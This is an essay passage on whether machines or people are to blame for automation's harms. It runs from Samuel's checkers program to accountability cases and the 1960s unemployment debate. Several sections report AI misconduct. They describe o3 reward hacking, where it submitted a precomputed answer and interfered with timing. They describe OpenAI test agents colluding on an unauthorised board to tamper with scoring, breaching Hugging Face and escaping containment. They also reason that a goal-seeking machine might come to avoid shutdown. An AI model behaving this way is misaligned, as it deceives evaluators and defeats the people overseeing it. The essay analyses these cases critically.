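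Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found the theory of computing, answered what he called Lady Lovelace's objection, that machines can't originate anything, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He doubted that people are original in any stronger sense than machines, since a person's original work may just grow out of what they were taught. He also considered a variant of the objection, that machines can never surprise us. He said they often surprised him, largely because he had calculated too hastily or too little. He thought that people who believe machines can't surprise us assume that anyone who understands a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

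A defender of Lovelace can say that surprises like these are due more to Turing's haste than to the machine. That is a fair point about originality, but it doesn't help much with prediction. The fact that a more careful person could have worked out what a machine would do doesn't protect someone who has to decide whether to leave it running.

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman applied this to learning programs in their 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*, which included Samuel's checkers paper. They accepted that a computer does only what its program tells it to do. But they argued that being able to write general rules for learning does not enable a programmer to foresee the results after the machine has carried out millions of operations and the task itself has affected what it learned.

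The checkers paper has several examples of this. Bad play by an opponent frequently led the program to make the wrong corrections. The program also credited the positions just before a spectacular move instead of the quiet moves that had set it up. Early on, its learning oscillated. Samuel traced this to a seemingly trivial cause, which was that the program compared new scores with scores it had computed before the latest change in the weights. He likened the effect to the instability that long delays cause in a feedback loop, which was Wiener's own subject.

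Another surprise was that after 28 games, the version that adjusted its weights still had not learned how to win an endgame with two kings against one in a corner of the board. Wiener had noticed that checkers programs were clumsy at this stage, and he blamed their use of the same strategy throughout the game.

All of these faults followed from rules that Samuel had written, and he seems to have found them mainly by running the program and studying its games. The machine's speed made it hard to find them any other way. It took 7.5 milliseconds to score a position with 16 features, so it could score up to 4,000 positions in the 30 seconds it had for a move. A person could have checked any one of them by hand, but not all of them before the program moved.

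### Why Samuel could always stop it

Samuel was in no danger of losing control. He could change the limits on the look-ahead by hand, or go back to an earlier set of weights if the learning went wrong. He also had good ways of telling when to step in. The program regularly listed its leading features, and he could switch off the learning and test it on published games by checkers masters. At each position the program counted the legal moves it rated lower than the master's choice and those it rated higher. If L and H are the totals for a whole game, Samuel's measure of agreement was (L − H)/(L + H). The measure is +1 for a program that always ranks the master's move first and −1 for one that always ranks it last.

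Samuel could do all this because he had chosen his problem well. He explained that an activity suitable for such experiments should have a definite goal, at least one known measure of progress toward it, and definite, known rules. There should also be a body of knowledge to test the machine against, and enough people should know the activity to understand what the machine does. He noted that many economically important problems lack definite, known rules.

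Wiener's war machine meets almost none of these conditions. Nuclear war has no settled rules, and there is no annotated record of past nuclear wars to test the machine against.

Samuel's reply therefore does little to weaken Wiener's main argument, which was about whether people can predict what a machine will do and stop it in time. Telling people that a machine only follows instructions doesn't help them understand it any sooner.

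Samuel's account helps against the fear that a machine might turn on its makers out of some ambition that came from nowhere, and it could comfort a reader frightened by Wiener's talk of genies. The idea of subsidiary intentions is less comforting. If a machine derives its intermediate aims from the goal people gave it, and being switched off would prevent it from reaching that goal, then avoiding being switched off could be one of those aims, without anyone having put it in separately. The checkers player could never have acted on an aim like that, because it could affect a game only by moving pieces on a board.

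### Programs that pursue the score

In 1959 Samuel also described, but set aside, an approach to machine learning in which an engineer starts with a randomly connected network and shapes its behaviour by reward and punishment. He thought this should lead to general-purpose learning machines, but that practical ones were a long way off. Today's large language models are much closer to this design than to the checkers player. Their makers choose a network, a great deal of text and a training procedure, which usually includes rewards for good answers, rather than supplying a list of 38 features. The training then sets billions of weights that nobody wrote.

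METR, a research group that tests AI systems, gave programming and AI research tasks to o3, a model that OpenAI released in spring 2025, and used software to score the results. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which METR published that June, reports that o3 sometimes got a high score without doing the work. In one run, it was supposed to write a faster program, but it found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, handed that in, and interfered with the timing. METR found this general kind of behaviour in 39 of 128 runs (about 30 per cent) on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set. It suggested that the rates differed because in the research tasks the model could see exactly how the software would score it.

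Samuel had spotted a similar loophole in his own design. The checkers program learned by making its quick score agree with a later one. He realised that it could make the two agree perfectly by basing the score on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, but the score would then be useless. He prevented this by forcing the program to keep the piece advantage in its calculations. He could do this because he had only one program and one score to consider, and had time to think about them.

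On Samuel's account, o3's tricks were subsidiary intentions. OpenAI trained the model to do well on tasks that could be scored, METR gave it some, and it found a way to score well. That reasonably describes where the behaviour came from, but METR wanted faster programs, not a model that tampered with the clock, and the trick was harder to predict from the instructions than to explain by them afterwards. The figures are better evidence about whether people can predict a model's behaviour than about whether they can stop it, because these were tests and METR could discard a bad result, much as Samuel could discard a bad game. They also don't show how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use, because the rate on one set of tasks was about forty times the rate on the other.

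Samuel attributes a program's intentions to the programmer, but that may not be enough to make the programmer responsible for the results. People usually also ask whether he could have known what would happen and whether he could have prevented it, and with a learning program the answer to both may be no.

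## Who is to blame when an automated system does harm?

Blaming a machine can let a person escape blame, as Samuel complained. But he assumed that some person is always at fault and that people usually blame the machine, and there are cases against both assumptions.

### How nobody comes to answer for a harm

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave an influential account of the problem in "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996). Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she held that a person is to blame for a harm if something he did caused it and he was at fault in doing it. He is accountable if he steps forward and answers for it. Nissenbaum feared that as computers took over more work, there would be more harms for which nobody stepped forward, either because people were honestly puzzled about who was to blame or because they were avoiding blame. "Accountability in an Algorithmic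 Society" (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates her argument and extends it to machine learning.

She described four barriers to accountability. The first, "many hands", makes it hard to tell who caused the harm. No single person in a software company makes all the decisions, different groups write different parts of a program, the program relies on other companies' programs, and the hardware may be faulty too. The second, "bugs", makes it hard to tell whether anyone was at fault. Programmers call errors inevitable in any large system, so people come to treat mistakes that somebody could have caught as unavoidable.

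The third barrier is scapegoating the computer so that no person answers for the harm. Nissenbaum observed that once people find one explanation for an injury, they tend to underestimate the part other people played. The last barrier is ownership without liability, in which companies own the software but disclaim responsibility for what it does, typically in terms of service that the customer clicks through.

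The third barrier is almost exactly what Samuel complained about. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet helps to cause the death but intends nothing. Samuel held that machines have no will, so he would have agreed. But a company can avoid blame through the other three barriers even if nobody criticizes computers. Developers, as well as critics, can also make a computer look like the culprit. Cooper and colleagues point out that developers describe their own systems as intelligent, which suggests an agent that could be at fault.

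### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computerized radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) lists six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which it gave patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the fault. If a technician quickly typed a wrong series of commands, the machine could release radiation while its display showed an error and indicated that the patient had received none. A technician who believed the display might then give the dose again.

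The first known overdose was in Marietta, Georgia. According to a timeline from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the hospital's physicist called AECL to ask whether an overdose was possible, and three days later the company told him it was not. The next month a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose, and AECL sent an engineer to investigate. The Online Ethics Center reports that the company declared the system several orders of magnitude safer, but the accidents continued. The center lists overconfidence in the software and a poor response to complaints among the causes.

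Nissenbaum used the case as an example of many hands, because several programmers and executives had a part in the machine. The case also shows the problem with using bugs as an excuse. The software error may have been an honest mistake at first, but after the physicist's call AECL could no longer say that nobody had raised the possibility.

In 1986 the *New York Times* ran a report with the words "Computer Mistake" in the headline. It began by saying that a computer malfunction had apparently caused the overdoses. Samuel would have disliked that the report blamed the machine and did not mention an executive who had underestimated the risk. Worse, the last accident was in January 1987, so at least one patient was overdosed after the paper had reported the problem.

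But the headline was also right about the immediate cause, which was faulty software. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who said they felt pain. Blaming the computer spared people who deserved little or no blame. It also didn't protect the manufacturer, AECL, for long, because many people sued the company. Someone who hears that a computer failed can still ask who built it and who checked it.

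### When nobody could have known

Samuel does not seem to have considered that, when an automated system does harm, there might be no human failing to hide. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that such cases would become more common with learning machines.

He began from the ordinary view that it is fair to hold a person responsible only if he knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. For most machines, this means the operator is responsible if the machine works as its maker said it would, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. If you burn your house down with a candle, it is your own fault, but if the candle explodes, it is the manufacturer's. Occasionally neither is at fault, and society bears the cost. For example, a technician on Earth might be steering a vehicle on Mars, with a 20-minute delay for each signal, and lose it in a hole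 during a sandstorm.

Matthias thought learning machines broke this rule because their behaviour keeps changing after they leave the factory. For example, an elevator system in an office tower might learn from the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, he misses a meeting, and the company loses a lot of money. The operator never agreed to this, because no manual could have described it. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the system had changed its own settings to suit the building. The system learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors to work. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but that proof would not rule out a long wait on a particular day.

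In Matthias's account, people gradually lose control of their machines. A programmer who writes every instruction can check them all. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from a stored list of facts and rules, people can still read the list and correct it. They can only test a neural network's behaviour, and if the network keeps learning in use, the tests go out of date. Supervision does not solve the problem, because people mostly want these machines for jobs that are too fast for a human to supervise or in places where there is no expert. Wiener had made several of the same points, but he concluded that people should be more careful, while Matthias concluded that it would sometimes be unjust to blame them.

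AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* replies with the history of elevators, which used to have human operators. When elevators became automatic, liability moved to the manufacturer for a faulty design, the building's owner for poor maintenance, or the passenger for misuse, and nobody seems to have complained of a gap. This shows that people can rearrange responsibility when they need to. But those elevators followed fixed instructions, unlike the ones Matthias was writing about.

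A better reply starts from a footnote in which Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators if it did not properly advertise their dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it is most of what people want to know after an accident. A manufacturer who can't predict what his machine will do at least knows that he can't. He still chooses whether to sell it, to whom, with what warnings, and with what limits on how far it can change itself. Similarly, we hold the owner of a dangerous dog responsible even though he could not have predicted whom it would bite.

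Another of Matthias's examples is a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping, and runs into a child and injures him. Matthias asks why exactly the manufacturer should be responsible. One plausible answer is that the manufacturer sold a robot for use in family apartments and left it free to learn to gallop.

Matthias could say that sometimes there is no safer machine to sell, and society can't do without the risky one. That isn't true of a toy, though it may be true of another of his cases, a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist.

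A machine worth having will still sometimes do harm even though everyone took reasonable care with it. Such cases are much like the vehicle lost on Mars, and a society can cover the cost as it does for other accidents, through insurance and taxes. It is harder to tell these cases apart from carelessness. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program for detecting skin cancer that its developers expect to be right 94 per cent of the time. If it is wrong about 6 per cent of the time in use, the developers can fairly say that they expected mistakes. If it is wrong much more often, they may say the same thing or call it a bug, when the real reason is that they trained it on patients unlike those it is now used on. Because developers can pass off carelessness as an honest accident, it matters whether they stated the expected error rate beforehand and whether anyone kept checking it.

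### Blaming the nearest person

Elish describes the opposite of what Samuel complained about. In what she calls a "moral crumple zone", the human operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to unclog a pipe accidentally cut off the cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as it should have, but a relief valve then stuck open and water drained away. Other valves should have let in more water, but someone had left them closed after a test two days earlier. The operators thought there was too much water in the system and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium in the core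 melted.

Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made the accident worse, but they had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know and had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but still reported that without human failures this would have been a minor incident.

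The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board, followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in charge. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. At the steepest angles the computer rejected its own readings and stopped the stall warning, which came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Airbus had begun replacing the sensors on that model, but not yet on this plane. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

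Elish also looks at the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. The local police chief soon said Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. Video showed the driver glancing down just before the crash. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and that the Volvo's own automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

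The people in these stories deserved some of the blame. The pilots of Flight 447, for example, had enough height and information to recover. But Elish makes a good case that the operators got more than their share. Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents, so it can't show how often this happens. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, whose operators could not have known that anything was wrong. By the time most people heard about those accidents, inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer.

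These cases are still awkward for Samuel's argument. Newspapers covering Three Mile Island blamed human failings, as he wanted, but their story was misleading because it blamed only the people in the control room. Saying that people are at fault is not much use without saying which people, and the designers, managers and regulators usually get less press attention.

Confidence in machines can make this worse. When Airbus introduced its first airliner with fully computerized controls in the 1980s, an aviation expert told a reporter the plane would be smart enough to protect everyone on board from "any dumb moves by the pilot". If people believe that about a plane and it crashes, they will naturally suspect the pilot. Elish adds that American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. She still credits automation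 with making air travel much safer overall.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent here is a program that uses a language model to carry out a long task by itself. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a very difficult test of hacking skill. About 1,200 began exchanging messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and roughly 700 eventually joined the attack.

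OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent a total of six days working at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) published a summary under the same title.

According to the summary, the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the test's scoring software worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. The agent that set up the message board had concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately. The researchers found that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent.

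According to this, the models were the immediate cause, but that does not make them wicked. They were trying to get a high score, much as o3 had in METR's tests a year earlier.

The summary has much less about the people. The researchers' agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in relation to the attack. It did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and repair plans were. Greenblatt discloses these limits and says the researchers took no payment from OpenAI. His summary is still lopsided, because it identifies several agents by name or number but names no OpenAI employees.

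Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which someone is accountable if he has to explain himself to a forum that can question, judge and perhaps punish him. The three researchers fell short of being such a forum, because they could question OpenAI only within limits it had agreed to and had no power to punish anyone.

Some of the most important facts about human responsibility came from OpenAI itself. Greenblatt reports that in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, the company described agents using unauthorised message boards in training since May. It also said that the breach of its own infrastructure had continued past 13 July, the last day in the researchers' main data. This does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the boards in May. OpenAI's account would be more useful if it explained why the tests went ahead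 despite someone knowing, or why nobody knew.

Matthias's gap does not seem to cover this case. METR had published its findings about o3 thirteen months earlier, so any developer could have known that models sometimes cheat, even if perhaps nobody could have predicted the message board or the choice of Hugging Face as a target. OpenAI also chose the test, trained the models and decided where to run them. Questions about blame should therefore go to the company, though these facts don't settle who there was at fault, or how badly.

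Samuel could fairly have complained about some of the press coverage. The Axios list says that the agents "built an organization", that a "new boss" gave out jobs, and that they "sacrificed their own". SC Media UK's headline is *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. This language is lively and not exactly false, and Greenblatt's summary uses some of the same vocabulary. But these words suggest people with loyalties and guilty consciences, and a reader could easily conclude that only the agents were to blame.

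A few days later Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their testing environments, and that researchers did not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. In this account, the cause is the companies' inability to contain the agents they test. That can serve as an excuse, as programmers' talk of inevitable bugs can, but also as an accusation, because a company that can't guarantee containment has to explain why it runs the test.

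### What the critics asked for

In January 1980, fourteen months before Samuel's drafts, Wiener's follower Ronni Rosenberg submitted a master's thesis at MIT about computer systems too large for anyone to understand. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980) quotes Wiener's warning about giving machines the wrong goals. An IBM research contract paid for the thesis, and her supervisor was Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and well-known critic of how people used computers.

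Rosenberg wanted people to take more responsibility for computers. She quoted Weizenbaum's 1972 complaint that responsibility had "altogether evaporated" because humans were no longer responsible for the machine's output. Some people were already suggesting that computers should share responsibility for decisions, but she doubted that this could mean anything to the people affected. She thought society was largely unjustified in handing responsibility to computers.

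The person in her thesis who does attack the computer is Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff during the Vietnam War, who regretted that "we have become slaves to these damned computers". Moorer was a powerful man who used computers, not a follower of Wiener, and he had decisions of his own to answer for. He sounds much like the people Wiener accused of hiding behind their machines.

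So, judging by their own words, Wiener, Weizenbaum and Rosenberg were mostly asking for what Samuel said their kind of talk would undermine. We can't tell from their words what effect they had, and some readers may have become readier to excuse the people in charge. Rosenberg also wrote that incomprehensible systems become "autonomous" authorities that nobody can challenge. Taken literally, that would excuse everyone, since it is hard to blame people for failing to control something that nobody can control. She meant it as a reason not to depend on such systems, but a company could use almost the same words after an accident to explain why it was not to blame.

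## Was automation blamed for unemployment that policy had caused?

From the late 1940s to the mid-1960s, Americans argued about whether machines would take their jobs. This debate is a good test of Samuel's charge because we know what happened next. Many people thought automation was causing the high unemployment of the time, but President Kennedy's economic advisers thought the cause was too little spending, which the government could have corrected. If the advisers were correct, people, including some of Wiener's followers, were blaming machines for a failure of policy.

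### The warnings

In his 1949 essay, Wiener had predicted factories almost without employees. A year later, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he argued that this would ruin workers because the automatic machine was the precise equivalent of slave labour, and anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its economic conditions. A history of the debate in The American Interest quotes his forecast of unemployment that would make even the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". He expected white-collar workers to suffer along with manual ones, and he warned the trade unions.

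Donald Michael (1962) coined the word "cybernation" in *Cybernation*, a report for the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions in California. He adapted it from Wiener's "cybernetics" to avoid repeating "automation and computers". Michael was clearly a follower of Wiener in Samuel's sense, and he quoted Wiener's *Science* article at length, including the passage about checkers programs that escape their makers' control.

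Michael collected figures from industries that were producing more with fewer people. Chemical companies had cut production jobs by 3 per cent since 1956 while their output rose by 27 per cent. The car industry had shrunk from 746,000 workers in 1955 to 614,000. Unions said that manufacturing had lost 1.5 million blue-collar jobs in six years. Michael doubted that service jobs would absorb these people, because machines were replacing service workers too. Automatic elevators had already displaced 40,000 operators in New York, and in 1960 the Census Bureau needed only 50 statisticians for tabulations that had taken 4,100 in 1950.

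These figures are less alarming than they look. Several start from a peak, such as 1955, a boom year for cars. They also cover only industries where jobs were disappearing, so they don't measure what was happening to employment overall. Michael's better point was that cybernation would mostly lead employers "not to hire rather than to fire". That would delay the consequences and make them hard to trace to their cause. He was particularly worried about the 26 million adolescents whom the Labor Department expected to look for work in the 1960s, about 30 per cent of whom would not have finished high school.

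The most famous warning came two years later, when the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of mostly left-wing intellectuals, activists and technologists, sent a statement to President Johnson on 22 March 1964. The three revolutions were in cybernation, weapons and human rights, but the statement was mainly about cybernation. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than before, while official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent. Unemployment was about 15 per cent among teenagers and about 30 per cent among Black teenagers.

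The Ad Hoc Committee thought even these figures were too low, because officials did not count people who had given up looking for work. It estimated that more than 8 million people wanted jobs but had none, twice the official number. It said the underlying cause was that machines' abilities were growing faster than many people could keep up with, and it saw a permanent class of poor and jobless people forming amid plenty.

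The committee blamed machines for unemployment almost explicitly, but it wanted more cybernation. It objected to the arrangement under which most people could get a decent income only by having a job. People had created that arrangement, and the committee asked others to change it by giving everyone an adequate income as a right.

### Two explanations of the same unemployment

One explanation for unemployment was what economists called structural. Charles Killingsworth argued for it in the 1960s and was still defending it at the end of the 1970s. Killingsworth (1979) defined structural unemployment as joblessness, usually long-term, that results from basic changes in the economy, such as new technology, the decline of an industry or its move to another region. On this account, employers may be looking for workers, but the unemployed have the wrong skills or live in the wrong place. Retraining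 might help them, but a general increase in spending would help much less.

According to Time's *The Economy*, Federal Reserve chairman William McChesney Martin warned in 1961 that a massive stimulus aimed at structural unemployment would cause inflation.

Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, led by Walter Heller, presented the other explanation to Congress on 6 March 1961 in *The American Economy in 1961* (Heller 1961). The Council's later paper, *An Answer to Arthur F. Burns*, summarised that explanation as being that unemployment had grown in recent years because of "deficiencies in total demand". Businesses were not hiring because they could not sell what more workers would produce. The government could correct this by spending more, cutting taxes so that people could spend more, or making it cheaper to borrow.

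This explanation leaves room for machines, and some arithmetic shows where they come in. If each hour of work produces more, the country needs fewer hours to produce the same amount. If the labour force grows, more people need jobs. Output must therefore grow fast enough to make up for both, less any fall in the hours each person works. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which Congress set up in 1964 to look into the question, expected output per hour to rise by 2.8 per cent a year and the labour force by 1.9 per cent. Working hours had been falling by up to 0.4 per cent a year. To stop unemployment from rising, output would have to grow by about

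2.8 + 1.9 − 0.4 = 4.3 per cent a year.

Output grew by 5.2 per cent a year from 1947 to 1953 but by only 2.4 per cent a year from 1953 to 1960. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress calculated that an extra 0.4 points of growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising in the later period. Over seven years, that shortfall adds up to 2.8 points, close to the 2.6-point rise in unemployment, from 2.9 to 5.5 per cent.

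The same arithmetic makes it hard to say that policy was the cause and automation was not. The Commission admitted that unemployment might have risen more slowly if output per hour had grown more slowly. It still blamed policy, because it thought slowing productivity would be disastrous for living standards, while raising demand was possible and desirable. That is a sensible reason, but it is partly a judgment about what ought to have changed. We make the same kind of judgment when we blame a house fire on the person who left the stove on, even though the fire also needed oxygen.

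### Telling them apart

If machines were making unskilled people unemployable, unemployment should have become more concentrated among the unskilled and in regions that were losing their industries, whereas weak demand should have raised it more or less everywhere.

Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, tested the structural explanation of unemployment, and the sociologist Daniel Bell described his results in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. Solow found that regional differences in unemployment had not increased between 1950 and 1960. The proportions of unemployment among different occupations and industries had not changed over ten years either. Unskilled workers had always been more likely to be out of work, but the structural explanation required their disadvantage to grow, and it had not.

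Bell also cited a Civil Service Commission survey of ten federal agencies with 1,325,000 employees, which found that computers had displaced 1,628 of them over three years. Most of those displaced moved to other jobs at the same level, and at most 2 per cent, about 33 people, lost their jobs. But the government was a growing employer, so we can infer little from these figures about a shrinking industry. A broader Labor Department study of 36 large industries found that 16 of them were unlikely to be computerised at all in the next ten years.

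Better evidence came a few months later, after unemployment had started to fall. The Commission reported that in 1965 the rate fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent for people with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8 to 4.1 per cent for those who had finished high school and gone no further, and from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent for college graduates. The rate fell most for the least educated, even in proportion to its starting level. They had hardly had time to learn new skills, so many of them must have been employable all along.

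The Commission compared the labour market to a queue in which employers start at the front and take as many people as they need. A person's place in the queue depends on education, skill and prejudice, and how far down employers go depends on demand. When employers can choose among many applicants, they may ask for a high school diploma even if the job does not need one, and it then looks as if the job has become too difficult for people without diplomas.

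The structuralists could still point to people who had stopped looking for work, whom neither Solow's comparison nor the official unemployment rate included. The Ad Hoc Committee was right to point this out. But it also wrote that unemployment among Black Americans could not be expected to fall substantially. It added that raising demand fast enough to make full use of workers and factories had proved impossible in recent years and would probably get harder every year, a claim that the next few years would test.

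### Brozen's case against the minimum wage

Yale Brozen, an economist at the University of Chicago, agreed that people were wrongly blaming automation, but he blamed a different policy. In a lecture of May 1965, which Chicago Booth's *Don't Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage* reprints in edited form, he began with a mathematician who in 1949 had forecast "a decade or more of ruin and despair". Brozen did not name him but probably meant Wiener. He pointed out that since then civilian employment had grown from 59 million to 71 million, and factory workers' real hourly pay had risen by more than 40 per cent.

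Brozen thought the minimum wage was the main cause of high teenage unemployment, which was then about 14 per cent. In 1949 the federal minimum was 40 cents an hour, or 29 per cent of average pay in manufacturing. By September 1963 it was $1.25, or 51 per cent. An employer will not willingly pay a beginner more than his work is worth, so as the minimum rises, the least experienced people are the first to be priced out of jobs. Brozen argued that more automation would help them by making their work worth more.

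This plausibly explains part of the problem, and the Commission accepted that employers would take on more unskilled people if they cost less. But it does not explain overall unemployment, which fell in 1964 and 1965 although the minimum wage had just reached its new high. Brozen's estimate of the damage also can't be right. He said that slower wage growth over the previous decade would have meant 91 million jobs instead of 71 million, but the entire labour force averaged only 74 million people in 1964.

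### What happened to unemployment

Congress cut taxes in early 1964, shortly before the Ad Hoc Committee sent its letter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey* (2024) gives the average unemployment rate for each year, in per cent:

| 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

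These figures count strongly against the forecasts. Wiener had predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem a joke, but in the two decades after he wrote, the worst year was 1958, at 6.8 per cent. Computers spread throughout the 1960s, while unemployment fell by nearly half.

They also made the Commission's work easier. Congress created it in August 1964, during what the historian Andrew Meade McGee calls an "automation panic". His *Confronting Automation* describes a public worried that machines would put millions out of work, and interest groups that demanded action but disagreed about what to do. By the time the Commission reported in February 1966, unemployment had fallen to 3.8 per cent, according to the Conversable Economist (2014), and some people were more worried about inflation.

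In its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, the Commission rejected the view that the country was about to produce so much that paid work would become obsolete. It said that the evidence did not support this view and that the idea diverted attention from real problems. Technology, it wrote, "eliminates jobs, not work". Excluding farms, output per hour had grown by 2.5 per cent a year since the war, compared with 2 per cent before it, which was faster but not revolutionary. The Commission called the high unemployment that had led to its creation "the consequence of passive public policy", and said that policy would also be to blame if unemployment crept up again.

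The members were equally opposed to complacency, and their recommendations were surprisingly close to what people alarmed about automation had been asking for. They wanted the government to provide jobs for people who could not find work and to guarantee every family a minimum income.

There are reasons to be cautious about this verdict. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the Commission had been given the job of dispelling the fear of technological unemployment. Two of its fourteen members were Solow and Bell, and Bell had published his own conclusion half a year before the report came out. But Walter Reuther, the president of the car workers' union, was also a member, and his union's members had as much to fear from automation as anyone. He and four other members of the Commission complained that the report lacked urgency, but they signed it and wrote that its analysis was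 on the whole sound.

### The war and the draft

After the tax cut, the United States sent large combat forces to Vietnam in 1965 and began to spend heavily on the war. The American Interest credits the war with the low unemployment of the late 1960s. The Commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, credited the tax cut and other fiscal measures with the improvement up to early 1966, but expected the war to reduce unemployment further.

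The timing supports Bowen's account of the first part of the fall in unemployment. The average rate fell from 5.7 per cent in 1963 to 4.5 per cent in 1965, when the build-up had only begun to affect the economy. That is a little over half of the decline from 1963 to 1969. Some of the rest must be due to the war, but yearly averages can't show how much.

It is also hard to say how much the tax cut helped. *The Kennedy-Johnson Tax Cut*, a revisionist history, points out that most accounts of its success come from participants, including Heller. The economy had been recovering from a recession since 1961 and might have kept recovering without the cut.

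The war spending matters less to the question about machines than it seems to. If it put people to work whom automation had supposedly made useless, then they were not useless, and the demand explanation is right whether the demand came from tax cuts or from the war. Bell had quoted an economist who asked whether anyone believed there would still be unemployment if the country fought another war like Korea. The war does weaken a different claim, that a peacetime government could have got unemployment down to 3.5 per cent and kept it there.

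The draft is a more serious problem, because it can lower the unemployment rate without creating any civilian jobs. The official rate covers only civilians, so an unemployed man who is drafted is no longer counted. A man who leaves a job to join the army also leaves an opening for someone else. With a labour force of about 74 million, removing 740,000 people who would otherwise have been unemployed lowers the rate by about one point. The draft took young men, who had unusually high unemployment, so it probably lowered the rate after 1965. It can't account for much of the improvement before then, or for the gains among older people with little schooling.

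### What the averages hide

The Commission limited its conclusion to the general level of unemployment and acknowledged that some workers had lost their jobs to machines. On average, 3.9 million people were unemployed in 1964, but 14.1 million were unemployed at some point during the year, and between a third and a half of those had lost their old jobs for good or indefinitely.

Farming was by far the largest case. From 1947 to 1964 output per hour on farms rose by 5.7 per cent a year while farm output rose by only 1.4 per cent a year, so the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million. Most of this change came from tractors, harvesters and chemicals, and none of it came from computers. Many of those who left were Black workers from the rural South, who arrived in the cities as factories were cutting the semi-skilled jobs they might have taken. The Commission wrote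 that too many of those leaving the land had "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto".

Coal mining lost 46 per cent of its jobs between 1947 and 1954, and in the mining towns of Appalachia there was often no other work. People disagreed about why the jobs had gone. The Commission counted miners among the workers who had lost their jobs to new technology, Bell blamed competition from oil and gas, and Brozen thought miners' wages were too high. All three may have played a part.

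In 1964 the unemployment rate was 9.8 per cent for nonwhite workers and 4.6 per cent for white workers. The Commission calculated that if nonwhite workers kept the same share of each occupation, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national average, because the jobs open to them were growing so slowly. This was the strongest part of the structural case. But poor schooling and discrimination, both human failings, kept these workers in declining occupations.

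People who blamed automation for the general level of unemployment were mostly wrong, because the cause was a failure of policy. But machines often did eliminate particular jobs, and policy failed there by doing so little for the people who lost them.

It is harder to show that the mistake did any damage. The structural explanation could have done harm by giving Martin a reason to oppose a stimulus, and three years passed between Heller's statement to Congress and the tax cut. But many opponents of a stimulus simply disliked deficits. The Ad Hoc Committee itself complained about "budget-balancing economists", and its remedy would have raised demand, since poor people who are given an income generally spend it. Acting on the Triple Revolution statement might therefore have reduced unemployment, even though the statement was wrong about the cause.

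### Young workers today

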